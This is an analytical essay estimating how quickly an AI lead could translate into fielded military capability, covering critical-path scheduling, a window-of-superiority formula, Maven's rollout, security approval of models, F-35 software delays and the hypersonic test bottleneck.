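# How long it takes to turn an AI lead into fielded military forces

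## What has to happen between a better design and a fielded force?

Fielding a weapon, which means moving it from development to the units that will use it, tends to be slow. The costliest US weapon programmes now take more than twelve years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

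Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought new attention to this old subject. Many researchers and officials expect that within about ten years AI systems will match the most competent people in every kind of intellectual work, a level known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). A country that got there first might design better weapons and plan better campaigns than anyone else. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a race to AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Proposals like this one depend on how soon a large lead in AI would make a country's armed forces stronger.

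The *capability lead* is how long it takes a rival to have AI as good as the leader has now. Recent estimates put open Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, or closer to seven according to the research group Epoch AI, as reported in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. These estimates compare released models, so they can miss any that laboratories keep to themselves.

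A *fielded force* means weapons in useful numbers, in the hands of units that have the training, supplies and readiness to use them. The *fielding lag* is the time from being able to design a weapon to having a fielded force equipped with it, so it includes the time spent on design.

### The steps, and which of them can overlap

*Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, an online guide from Defense Acquisition University, the US Department of Defense's training school, describes the department's standard order of steps for large new weapons. Engineers build prototypes, finish the design and put it through developmental testing. A factory then makes a small first batch, and troops try the weapon in operational tests. Officials decide on full-rate production and deployment only after those tests.

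Design begins with a decision about what the weapon must do and ends with drawings that a factory can follow. Technicians also build a prototype, a working example that they may make by hand with tools no production line would use. Developmental testing checks whether the weapon meets its specification, for example whether a missile's motor burns evenly and its seeker finds the target. Operational testing checks whether ordinary soldiers can make it work in rain and dust while someone jams their radios. If the weapon fails either kind of test, engineers have to revise the design.

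The company then has to build a factory or convert one it already has. Either way, it needs machine tools, moulds, inspection equipment and people who know how to run them. It also needs materials and parts, and each parts supplier has its own factory and its own lag. A missile line cannot finish a missile without a rocket motor, however many airframes it has. Once these are in place, the *production ramp* begins, the period when output rises from the first unit to the planned rate while workers learn the job and inspectors reject many of the units. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, argues that even if everybody had AGI, someone would still have to rearrange assembly lines, find raw materials and hire skilled tradespeople, and that general-purpose robots remain clumsy at much of the work.

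The last steps happen inside the armed forces. Crews train to use the weapon, and mechanics train to repair it. Commanders work out a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with the weapon that covers which units carry it, who may order its use, and what everyone else does meanwhile. Then the forces have to move the weapon to the war and keep it supplied with ammunition, fuel and spare parts.

Many of these steps can overlap. A US statute published on GovInfo permits low-rate production of a new system in the smallest quantity that will supply units for operational tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase afterwards. If the batch exceeds ten per cent of the planned total, the Secretary of Defense has to give reasons. This caution makes sense because a fault found late in testing means reworking every unit already built. Instructors can also draft manuals while working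 from prototypes, and a company willing to take the risk can start its factory before the tests finish.

Other steps have to wait for earlier ones to finish. Manufacturers can't finish tooling until the design stops changing, and crews can't complete their training until the weapon exists. These dependencies set a minimum lag that extra money and staff may not shorten.

### The critical path

GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, a guide to judging schedules, describes a project's *critical path* as the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish. Steps off the path have float, meaning they can slip by some amount without delaying the project.

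In an invented example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a missile takes 6 months to design. Testing and factory construction then start at the same time. Testing takes 9 months, and building and tooling the factory takes 14. Once both are done, production ramps up for 6 months, and units then train for 4 months with the missiles produced. The path through the factory takes 6 + 14 + 6 + 4 = 30 months, and the path through testing takes 6 + 9 + 6 + 4 = 25 months. The fielding lag is therefore 30 months, and testing has 5 months of float, meaning it could run that much longer without delaying fielding.

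If an AI replaced the whole test programme with an overnight simulation, the lag would still be 30 months, because the factory takes longer to build than the tests take to run. If the AI also produced the design overnight, the lag would fall to 24 months, which is the time needed for the factory, the ramp and the training. With the original test programme, cutting factory construction from 14 months to 4 would save only 5 months, because testing would then take longer than construction. Shortening a step reduces the lag only while that step is on the critical path, and the critical path can change as steps get shorter.

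News about a single step gives little indication of when a force will be fielded. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported an announcement by Divergent Technologies and CoAspire that they had taken a cruise missile from concept to flight-tested hardware in 16 weeks. If accurate, that is remarkably fast for a first unit, but a planner can learn little from it about when a thousand missiles could be in depots with crews trained to use them.

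### One unit and useful numbers

The Pentagon uses two dates to mark when a system is fielded. A system reaches *initial operational capability* when some of the units due to receive it have it and can operate and maintain it, and *full operational capability* when, generally, all of them do. Many programmes take more than a decade to reach even the first date, according to GAO. By contrast, the department's pathway for urgent battlefield needs aims to finish planning within a few weeks and development and production within months, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Selecting and Transitioning Pathways*. These are goals, and only for weapons below a cost ceiling, but they show how much the lag can vary with the kind of weapon and the urgency.

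How many units count as useful depends on the weapon and the war, and people disagree about the number even for the atomic bomb. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with the few bombs it had in the first year and quickly making more. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered after losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. This disagreement can't be settled, but both sides assumed that the bomb worked and argued about how many were available and how quickly more could be made. Any estimate of a fielding lag depends on how many weapons it assumes, and a forecaster who leaves that number out can make the lag look much shorter.

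### The window of superiority

With the terms fixed, the effect of an AI lead on the military balance comes down to a short sum. Start a clock on the day when the leader's AI becomes good enough to design some new weapon. The leader has a fielded force after its own fielding lag. The rival cannot begin until its AI reaches the same level, which happens one capability lead later, and then it needs its own fielding lag as well. The leader is ahead in the field between those two dates:

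window of superiority = capability lead + rival's lag − leader's lag

Suppose the lead is 12 months and the leader's lag is 30 months, as with the invented missile, while the rival's lag is only 18 because it can convert idle factories. The rival starts in month 12, so both sides field their missiles in month 30, and the leader has no window in which only it has the weapon. The table keeps the lead at 12 months and varies the lags.

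| Leader's lag (months) | Rival's lag (months) | Leader fields in month | Rival fields in month | Window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 24 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| 30 | 12 | 30 | 24 | −6 |

A negative window means that the rival gets there first, in spite of having started a year late.

If both sides need five years to field AI, a six-month lead still gives a six-month window of advantage, starting five years from now. The Cipher Brief's article therefore makes a common mistake when it calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Long lags do, however, make a lead easy to cancel. If the leader needs 60 months, a rival that is ten per cent quicker wipes out a six-month lead.

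Time saved by AI itself also does little to widen the window. If better AI takes six months off the leader's lag, it will probably take about six months off the rival's as well, because the rival will have equally good AI by the time its own lag begins. To gain time on the rival, the leader has to be faster at something the rival cannot copy along with the AI.

The formula assumes that the rival waits for its own AI to catch up, but the rival might steal the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that, with current security, AI companies cannot stop a determined state from taking their models. Such a theft would shrink the lead towards nothing, but the rival's lag would remain. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.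 The formula also treats one weapon at a time. It measures how long an advantage lasts but not how large it is, and having a slightly better drone for six months may change nothing.

### Would the window be decisive?

Much of the writing on AI races assumes an advantage far larger than a better drone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" the leader "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in full in Mateusz, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* that whoever leads on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage. He thought a lead of months might be enough if AI improved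 fast enough in that time.

The standard objection is that intelligence may turn into military power slowly. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale writes that a wonder weapon may need large amounts of energy and long physical experiments, fit badly with the forces around it, or fail in its first real use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI advances are rather unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. For *AI and International Security*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national-security figures, who often named adoption as the deciding factor instead. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb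 AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The best reply is in Kokotajlo's essay. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, thirty years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and one project might plausibly keep a lead that long. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world at 30 per cent or more.

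If both sides field weapons equally slowly, the rival's forces would still trail by the same number of months, and each month would represent more progress than it used to, so slow fielding alone does not defeat this argument. But the thirty-year gaps in Kokotajlo's examples were between fleets that had been built, so the comparison holds only if shipyards speed up along with laboratories. Pruet and colleagues describe a case where they don't. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, a century's worth of science would pass by 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The new sensors would also take time to field. If designs go out of date every few months and production takes longer than that to ramp up, the leader has to choose between a few of the newest weapon and a large stock of an older one.

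Even a large stock may fall short of Bostrom's definition. A victim with a few surviving nuclear missiles can still make an attack ruinous, and Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the United States was far more powerful than its opponents but failed to get the political result it wanted. The objection that conversion is slow is weakest where nobody has to manufacture anything. A cyberweapon needs only a computer, as pimpale notes, and new software can go into equipment that troops already have.

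## How soon could an AI lead improve the forces a country already has?

New software can be fielded without building a factory or ramping up production. This includes tools that plan supply and maintenance or help with staff work, programs that search sensor data for targets, and updates to drones and aircraft already in service. Without the factory and the production ramp, the hypothetical missile's timeline would fall from 30 months to 19, leaving only design, testing and training. A program that runs on computers the troops already own may take far less time.

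Officials report some very large gains from AI. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), an Army corps used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, to write a complete order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers. The job normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025), Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and drone imagery for the US government, described 20 people at Fort Bragg matching a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. He also described software that lets troops train a new image-recognition model in the field in hours or days, a task that used to take months. These comparisons come from officials with programmes to promote,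 and they measure effort at headquarters, where savings may not improve results in combat.

### Maven, from 2017 to 100,000 users

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to use algorithms to find and track objects in surveillance footage, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). It grew into the Maven Smart System, made by the US software company Palantir, which combines intelligence from many sources on one map, tracks targets and recommends weapons to use against them.

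Around 2022 the Pentagon began to split Project Maven between several offices. In November 2023, after nine months of work on requirements, NGA made its share a *programme of record*, which has a secure place in the defence budget (Defense Daily, *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record*). In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, initially for five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

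The number of Maven users rose quickly once the system had spread beyond its first customers. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September, after the war with Iran had raised demand. The Marine Corps gave dozens of units access in August 2025, but only through the military's secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Corps opened Maven to all its commands, on any network they may use, on 1 October 2026.

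These counts are rough. Whitworth counted users of NGA's part of Maven, so his figure may not be comparable with the later ones, and many account holders rarely use the system. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had about 13,000 accounts in 2024 but only about 2,500 regular users, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

Maven took about nine years to go from launch to wide use, although much of that time went into building it. About two years passed between the Palantir contract and use in every combatant command. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology blames part of the remaining delay on Maven not being a programme of record. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), she argued that the armed services don't organise training, maintenance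 and computing for a system until it has that status. She also thought that Maven would have grown more slowly if it had become a programme of record earlier, because users liked how little structure it had. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September.

### Thirty days for a new model

A country whose AI companies pulled ahead wouldn't have to repeat Maven's early years, because it could put the better model into a system that people already use. Maven had integrated Claude, a commercial model from the US company Anthropic, by March 2026, according to Bloomberg (2026). How soon the country's forces improved would then depend on how long a newly released model takes to reach military computers.

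In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, told its digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release". Buyers must treat deployment within that time as a primary criterion when they choose a model. The target is ambitious, and it is part of the department's third AI strategy in about four years, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

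Security approval is the main obstacle. Before a system can run on a military network, a senior official has to issue an *authorization to operate*, a formal decision to accept the security risk. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged in ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* that this can take up to 18 months. The January memo lists these authorizations among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement Congress hasn't written into law. Under the memo, offices must also accept each other's approvals more quickly.

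ChatGPT opened to users on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, at least eight months after the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2025 (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). In June 2026, OpenAI expected the service to open in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it opened on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing. Later versions should arrive faster because the contract and the platform now exist.

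That approval covers only unclassified work, although the January memo called for GenAI.mil to offer models "at all classification levels". The Pentagon is developing AI for classified networks and combat separately, according to Military Times. A model for a classified network has to run on computers cleared for secret data, which are scarce. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told Harper's conference audience that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and was asking Congress to pay for government-owned ones. An official then has to authorise the system for the network, and commands have to open accounts and train people to use it. Models that analyse imagery also go through accreditation by NGA, which announced a pilot scheme in August 2024 and had accredited two models by May 2025.

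### When the software itself is late

The F-35 fighter shows how late a software update can be. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion package that gives the jet a faster processor, more memory and new software. Many of the improvements in Block 4, a larger upgrade that includes new weapons and better radar, depend on it. The Pentagon expected TR-3 in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, announced a combat-capable version in June 2025. But GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts the first deliveries of combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

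Test pilots found that the new software didn't start reliably, and the radar and cockpit displays were unstable. Lockheed delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days the year before, and GAO identified TR-3 as the main cause. In July 2024 the Pentagon began accepting jets that couldn't fight, partly because more than 100 might otherwise have piled up at the company's facilities. It had accepted 174 by May 2025 and was using them for training.

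Block 4 has slipped further. In 2018 the programme planned to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026. It now plans to deliver fewer, in 2031 at the earliest. By 2021 the estimated cost had risen from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion. These are the latest public figures, because the Pentagon blocked the release of GAO's 2026 report on the upgrade (South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026)).

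Hardware also caused some of this delay, because the new processor's design was immature and a set of threat-detecting sensors was still in testing. Such problems are normal when software has to control an aircraft. An analyst can reject the label if Maven mislabels a truck, but a pilot whose radar display freezes may have no time to recover. Late software can also affect jets already in service. Air Force officials blamed part of the F-35's falling readiness in 2025 on new aircraft that couldn't fly their missions because of software delays, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

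### A better plan for the same magazine

Suppose the software arrives on time and works. A force has 1,000 missiles and fires 50 a day, one at each target, so it runs out after 20 days. An AI planner then lets it cover the same 50 targets with 35 missiles a day, 30 per cent fewer, perhaps by spotting targets that another unit has already hit or by assigning cheaper weapons to easy ones.

days until empty = stock ÷ (daily use × (1 − saving)) = 1,000 ÷ (50 × 0.7) ≈ 28.6

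The planner makes the missiles last about eight and a half days longer. The force covers about 1,430 targets instead of 1,000, which is as useful as having 430 extra missiles, but it gets this gain only once. To keep covering targets at the same rate after that, it needs a factory that delivers 35 missiles a day, instead of the 50 it would need without the planner.

The same software may also find targets faster, which pulls the other way.

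| Case | Targets per day | Missiles per day | Days until empty | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 50 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 30% saving | 50 | 35 | 28.6 | 1,430 |
| 30% saving and 50% more targets | 75 | 52.5 | 19 | 1,430 |

In the last case, the force hits harder but runs out of munitions a day earlier than it would have without AI. This may be the best choice if the war ends within 19 days, but it could be a disaster in a longer war. With Maven's help, US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, about 340 a day. Stanley asked afterwards whether the department had the supply chains to sustain that rate for months or years.

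Planning can matter more where equipment sits idle. The share of time that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Returning the fleet of more than 800 aircraft to the 2021 rate would add about 180 usable jets on an average day, more than Lockheed delivered to all its customers in 2024. Software could help by predicting failures and sending parts to the right base. But Lockheed found 48 parts, including canopies, that its suppliers can't make in sufficient numbers. Better planning can change which jets are grounded for lack of those parts, but beyond some point it can't reduce the number.

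### Is software the fastest route?

An AI lead could almost certainly improve existing forces faster than it could produce new weapons. Maven doubled its users in about eight months during 2026, while the most expensive US weapon programmes take more than a decade to deliver anything. A better model could plausibly improve targeting and staff work within months of its release, because the data already flows into headquarters.

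Supply and maintenance will probably take longer to improve, because the records are poor. A GAO audit found about 17,000 F-35 spare parts, worth up to $2.5 billion, missing from the Pentagon's system, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de F-35 uçaklarına ait yaklaşık 17 bin yedek parçanın Pentagon sisteminde kayıtlı*. About six per cent of the records valued a part at one cent or less. An AI planner may notice that a canopy priced at one cent is an error, but it can't find a canopy that nobody recorded, so someone has to check the warehouse in person. Stanley told the same audience that the department is "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not good at connecting its supply data. The January memo ordered every part of the department to submit a catalogue of its data within 30 days, though the Pentagon had already required such catalogues in May 2021.

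How quickly the software is installed is also a poor guide to how far commanders will rely on it. One former senior defence official suspected that the rush to expand Maven had left security flaws in it. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) argues that AI's effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology. An earlier study, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), stressed that these effects are deeply uncertain. Neither estimates how many months an AI lead would take to improve existing forces. Nobody has yet shown how much of the result in Iran was due to Maven.

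Slow approval could also eliminate the leader's entire advantage. ChatGPT's first approval took at least about eight months. If the leader takes that long to approve each new model, and a rival six months behind in AI takes two months, both sides will give their troops equally good models eight months after the leader develops its model.

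## How much of the time spent on designing and testing weapons could AI remove?

New software can reach troops on machines they already use, but a new missile or aircraft must first be designed and tested. GAO's 2026 assessment found that 43 of the 75 largest US weapon programmes had reached initial operational capability, taking 132 months (11 years) on average. Another 17 are expected to average 149 months. Over the past year the overall average rose from just under 12 years to just over 12. The true average is probably higher, because this one leaves out six programmes, most of them badly delayed, that have yet to set a new date. Liberty Nation News' *Pentagon Ponderously Slow to Field Weapons* quotes an earlier assessment in which programmes still in development were expected to take over 10 years.

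Programme offices told GAO that immature technology, faulty software and poor test results had delayed them. The Pentagon also tends to set a weapon's requirements before design begins, so engineers can spend years building something already outdated against current threats. Its "middle tier" route, which aims for a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, was meant to solve this. But 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. "This is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster," GAO's Shelby Oakley said in Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

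AI could plausibly help with some of these problems by writing software, running engineering analyses and standing in for some of the missing staff. MeriTalk's *GAO* reports that 40 of 48 programmes had staff shortages. The Air Force's T-7 training jet is late partly because it needed extra engineering analysis and more time for software, but also because its test aircraft sat idle with maintenance problems and a shortage of spare parts, according to UNIAN's *Пентагон перенес сроки поставок вооружения для армии США*. Officials could also save time without AI by refusing to start programmes with technology that isn't ready.

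### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. Engineers now call the resulting formula Amdahl's law, and it works for any project that speeds up in part:

new time = unaffected part + affected part ÷ speed-up

Suppose a hypothetical programme lasts eight years, half of it design work. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the programme takes 4 + 4 ÷ 10 = 4.4 years, which is only about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if design took no time, the programme would still take four years.

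Now split those four years into three of testing and one for making the first units and training their crews.

| Case | Design (years) | Testing (years) | First units and training (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Design 10 times faster | 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Design takes no time | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Design 10 times faster, testing halved | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.9 |
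| Design and testing both 10 times faster | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7 |

Once design is ten times faster, speeding it up further can save at most another 0.4 years, while halving the test time saves 1.5 years. An AI developer who wanted to shorten this programme further would do better to work on testing than on speeding up design.

The formula adds up the steps as if none of them overlapped, so it overstates the savings when they do. If testing starts halfway through the design work, the programme takes six years without AI (two of design before testing starts, three of testing and one for the first units) and 4.2 years with the tenfold speed-up. AI then saves 1.8 years, half the saving in the table.

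### A recent fast programme

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters, show how quickly a modern programme can move. General Atomics and Anduril won prototype contracts in April 2024 (Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*). Their aircraft first flew in August and October 2025 (TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*). By February 2026 the Air Force was testing how the drones carry weapons, and in early April a unit of operators finished an exercise in flying and looking after them (Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* (2026)). On 17 June the Air Force ordered both designs into production, 26 months after the prototype contracts.

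That order came four months early, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The service plans to buy more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually about 1,000. It bought the flying software separately from the airframes, under a common government-owned standard, so problems with one supplier's software need not delay the aircraft. It won't choose the main software supplier until summer 2027, about a year after ordering the airframes.

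These choices about contracts and overlap probably explain much of the speed, and other programmes could copy them without any better AI. The drones also carry no pilot, so a crash in testing means lost money and time but no deaths. The reported development time also somewhat understates how long the work took, because it leaves out what came before the contract. In Defence Industry Europe's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026), General Atomics said it went from contract to first flight in 15 months, but its president also credited many years of earlier investment.

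AI could shorten the whole schedule by less than the quick start suggests. If "the end of the decade" means December 2030, the Air Force will have needed 80 months to get from prototype contracts to its first 150 aircraft. An AI that designed and built the General Atomics prototype overnight would have saved 15 of those months, less than a fifth.

### Why physical tests are slow

A missile test needs a range, a stretch of sea or land that officials can clear of ships, aircraft and people, with radars, cameras and radio receivers along the route. The flight usually destroys the missile and the instruments it carries, so each test uses up a prototype. Bad weather or a ship in the test area can postpone the launch, and the next free slot may be months away.

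Ground tests also have queues. Engineers check heat shields in arcjet wind tunnels, which blast a sample with gas that an electric arc has heated to thousands of degrees. The number of working ones "can be counted on one hand", according to rebuilding.tech's *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*. Engine tests can yield little running time. In nine months of work on a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving faster than sound, the engine ran for a total of about 30 minutes, according to Defense Daily's *AFRL Test Sets New Record for Hypersonic Engine Thrust*.

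Safety certification adds paperwork that someone must take responsibility for. By October 2025, the Air Force had approved only seven of about 80 certification plans for the new presidential aircraft, according to UNIAN. An AI could draft the remaining plans quickly, but engineers would still have to check and sign them, and the Air Force would then have to carry out the tests in the plans.

AI can already speed up the work that follows a test. George Rumford, who directs the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, told Congress that staff often need weeks to validate and synchronise the data from one test, and that AI could reduce this to hours (Rumford (2025), in *Statement of Mr. George J. Rumford*). How much that helps depends on how soon the next test can happen. The time between two tests is roughly the time engineers need to analyse the results and redesign the weapon, or the wait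 for a test slot, whichever is longer.

Suppose a missile needs five flights, and engineers take four months to analyse each one and revise the design. This is how many months pass between the first flight and the fifth:

| | One slot a year | One slot a month |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign takes four months | 48 | 16 |
| AI redesigns overnight | 48 | 4 |

With one slot a year, the AI saves nothing. With one a month, it saves a year.

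### Hypersonic missiles, from one test a year to fifty

Hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, have been close to the slow end of that table. Rumford testified that a programme might historically have managed only one flight test a year, often trying out a new heat-shield material for the first time on a complete weapon. A failure could mean many months of waiting. Because tests were so scarce, designers chose thicker, heavier shields to be safe, which reduced the missile's range and agility.

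In 2023 the Pentagon was aiming for one hypersonic test flight a week. An official said in C4ISRNET's *Pentagon racing to restore US superiority in hypersonics* (2023) that the goal was meant to force a change in how and where the department tests, and that reaching it would take time. The main effort is now a programme called MACH-TB, which puts components and materials on commercial rockets and other vehicles so that engineers can test them at hypersonic speed before they build a whole missile. It aims for up to 50 flights a year, according to AVweb's *Pentagon Expands Hypersonic Testbed*. Old Global Hawk and Reaper drones collect the data, so a test doesn't have to wait for a fixed range.

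Some hypersonic test vehicles can now be reused. The Talon-A, a rocket-powered craft that drops from a carrier aircraft and lands on a runway, flew successfully in December 2024 and again in March 2025. These were the first US flights of a reusable hypersonic vehicle since the X-15 programme ended in 1968 (Seapower (2025)). Rumford expects the lessons from these flights to cut the time between flights of one vehicle from months to weeks (NSTXL's *Propelling Hypersonic Innovation Forward*). Stratolaunch (2026), which makes the Talon-A, announced in July that it had completed more than ten hypersonic flights. Counting from December 2024, that is six or seven a year, although other companies fly tests too. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, still called hypersonic testing a "national bottleneck" in March 2026, when it announced a flight of its own (Bistarkey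 (2026), in *Cassowary Vex Mission Success*).

Most of the fifty flights a year would carry parts and materials rather than finished weapons, and several programmes would share the flights. Complete missiles would still need flight tests, and they get very few. The Air Force started work on its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile in 2022 and has since cut the planned flight tests from seven to five, yet the programme still has almost no slack in its schedule, according to UNIAN. The service hopes to begin fielding the missile in fiscal year 2027 and to reach full production by 2029 (Eurasia Review's *U.S. Military Advances Hypersonic Development*). The Army's Dark Eagle is further along, but the Pentagon's testing office said in March 2026 that it wouldn't have enough data until early 2027 to judge whether the missile works in combat (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data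 On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026)).

A rival that copies a country's AI can't also copy its test ranges. If two countries have equally good AI, the one that runs flight tests three times as often will finish its redesigns sooner.

### Could simulation replace the flights?

Engineers already rely on simulation because flight tests alone can prove very little. A missile that worked only 55 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five perfect flights show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that its reliability is at least about 55 per cent. Showing that it is at least 90 per cent reliable with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row. At one flight a year, that would take 29 years, so confidence in the weapon has to come largely from models, ground tests and experience with similar designs.

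Better AI could run millions of simulated flights of a weapon in different weather, with slightly different parts, and find the combinations most likely to fail. If a program has only five real test flights, engineers could use them on those combinations. AI systems could also choose each wind-tunnel run based on the results of the last one, instead of following a plan written a year earlier. According to GAO, the Navy hopes that digital models will let it build fewer physical prototypes of its next attack submarine. For the software that flies a drone, simulation may well replace most flights, because the program can face thousands of simulated opponents a day and the physics of ordinary aircraft is well understood.

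Simulations are harder to trust for new designs. A simulation of a hypersonic missile depends on measurements, such as how fast a heat-shield material wears away at a given temperature, and on approximations that engineers have checked against past flights. If an AI proposes a new material or an unusual shape, those measurements may not exist. The simulation will still produce a result, but nobody can tell how wrong it is until a flight test. A country that wanted AI to give it much better weapons would presumably want new kinds of designs, for which the old data help least.

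This objection is weaker if the missing measurements are easy to get. Rumford's centre plans to use MACH-TB flights to calibrate its wind tunnels and simulations, so a few flights with a new material could support predictions about many missiles that use it. An AI might also work out more of the behaviour from basic physics and need fewer measurements. But the calibration flights have to come first, and they wait in the same queue that simulation was meant to shorten.

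Current practice is far from either possibility. A digital twin is a model of a weapon that updates itself with data from the real one. Only four of the 48 programmes GAO surveyed had built or planned a full digital twin, while at least 30 of 41 had tested or planned to test a physical prototype in realistic conditions. Only five planned to connect that prototype to a digital model in the way GAO recommends. One Army programme said the obstacles were the cost of tools and skilled staff, the difficulty of keeping a model accurate, and data that belongs to contractors. AI could make the models much cheaper to build, but it won't settle who owns the data, and it can't learn from test results it doesn't receive.

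Halving test time therefore looks plausible for weapons that resemble existing ones, such as a new drone with a proven engine. For a hypersonic missile, it looks optimistic until test flights become much more frequent. The invented eight-year programme would shrink to about three years in the first case and to more than four in the second.

Small demonstrators, like the cruise missile that flew after 16 weeks, already take less time to develop because they only need to fly. The rocket company Ursa Major told ExecutiveGov that it had a missile ready to fly eight months after signing the contract. Its rocket engine flew on 6 March 2026 and again six weeks later, on 20 April (Cutshaw (2026), *Targets team supports ARMD series tests*).

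### Fielding first and fixing later

A country at war can skip much of this testing by giving the weapon to its troops and fixing faults as the troops find them. Ukrainian drone makers work this way, redesigning their drones based on reports from the front. This suits cheap, plentiful weapons, because losing one does little harm and the next batch can include the fix.

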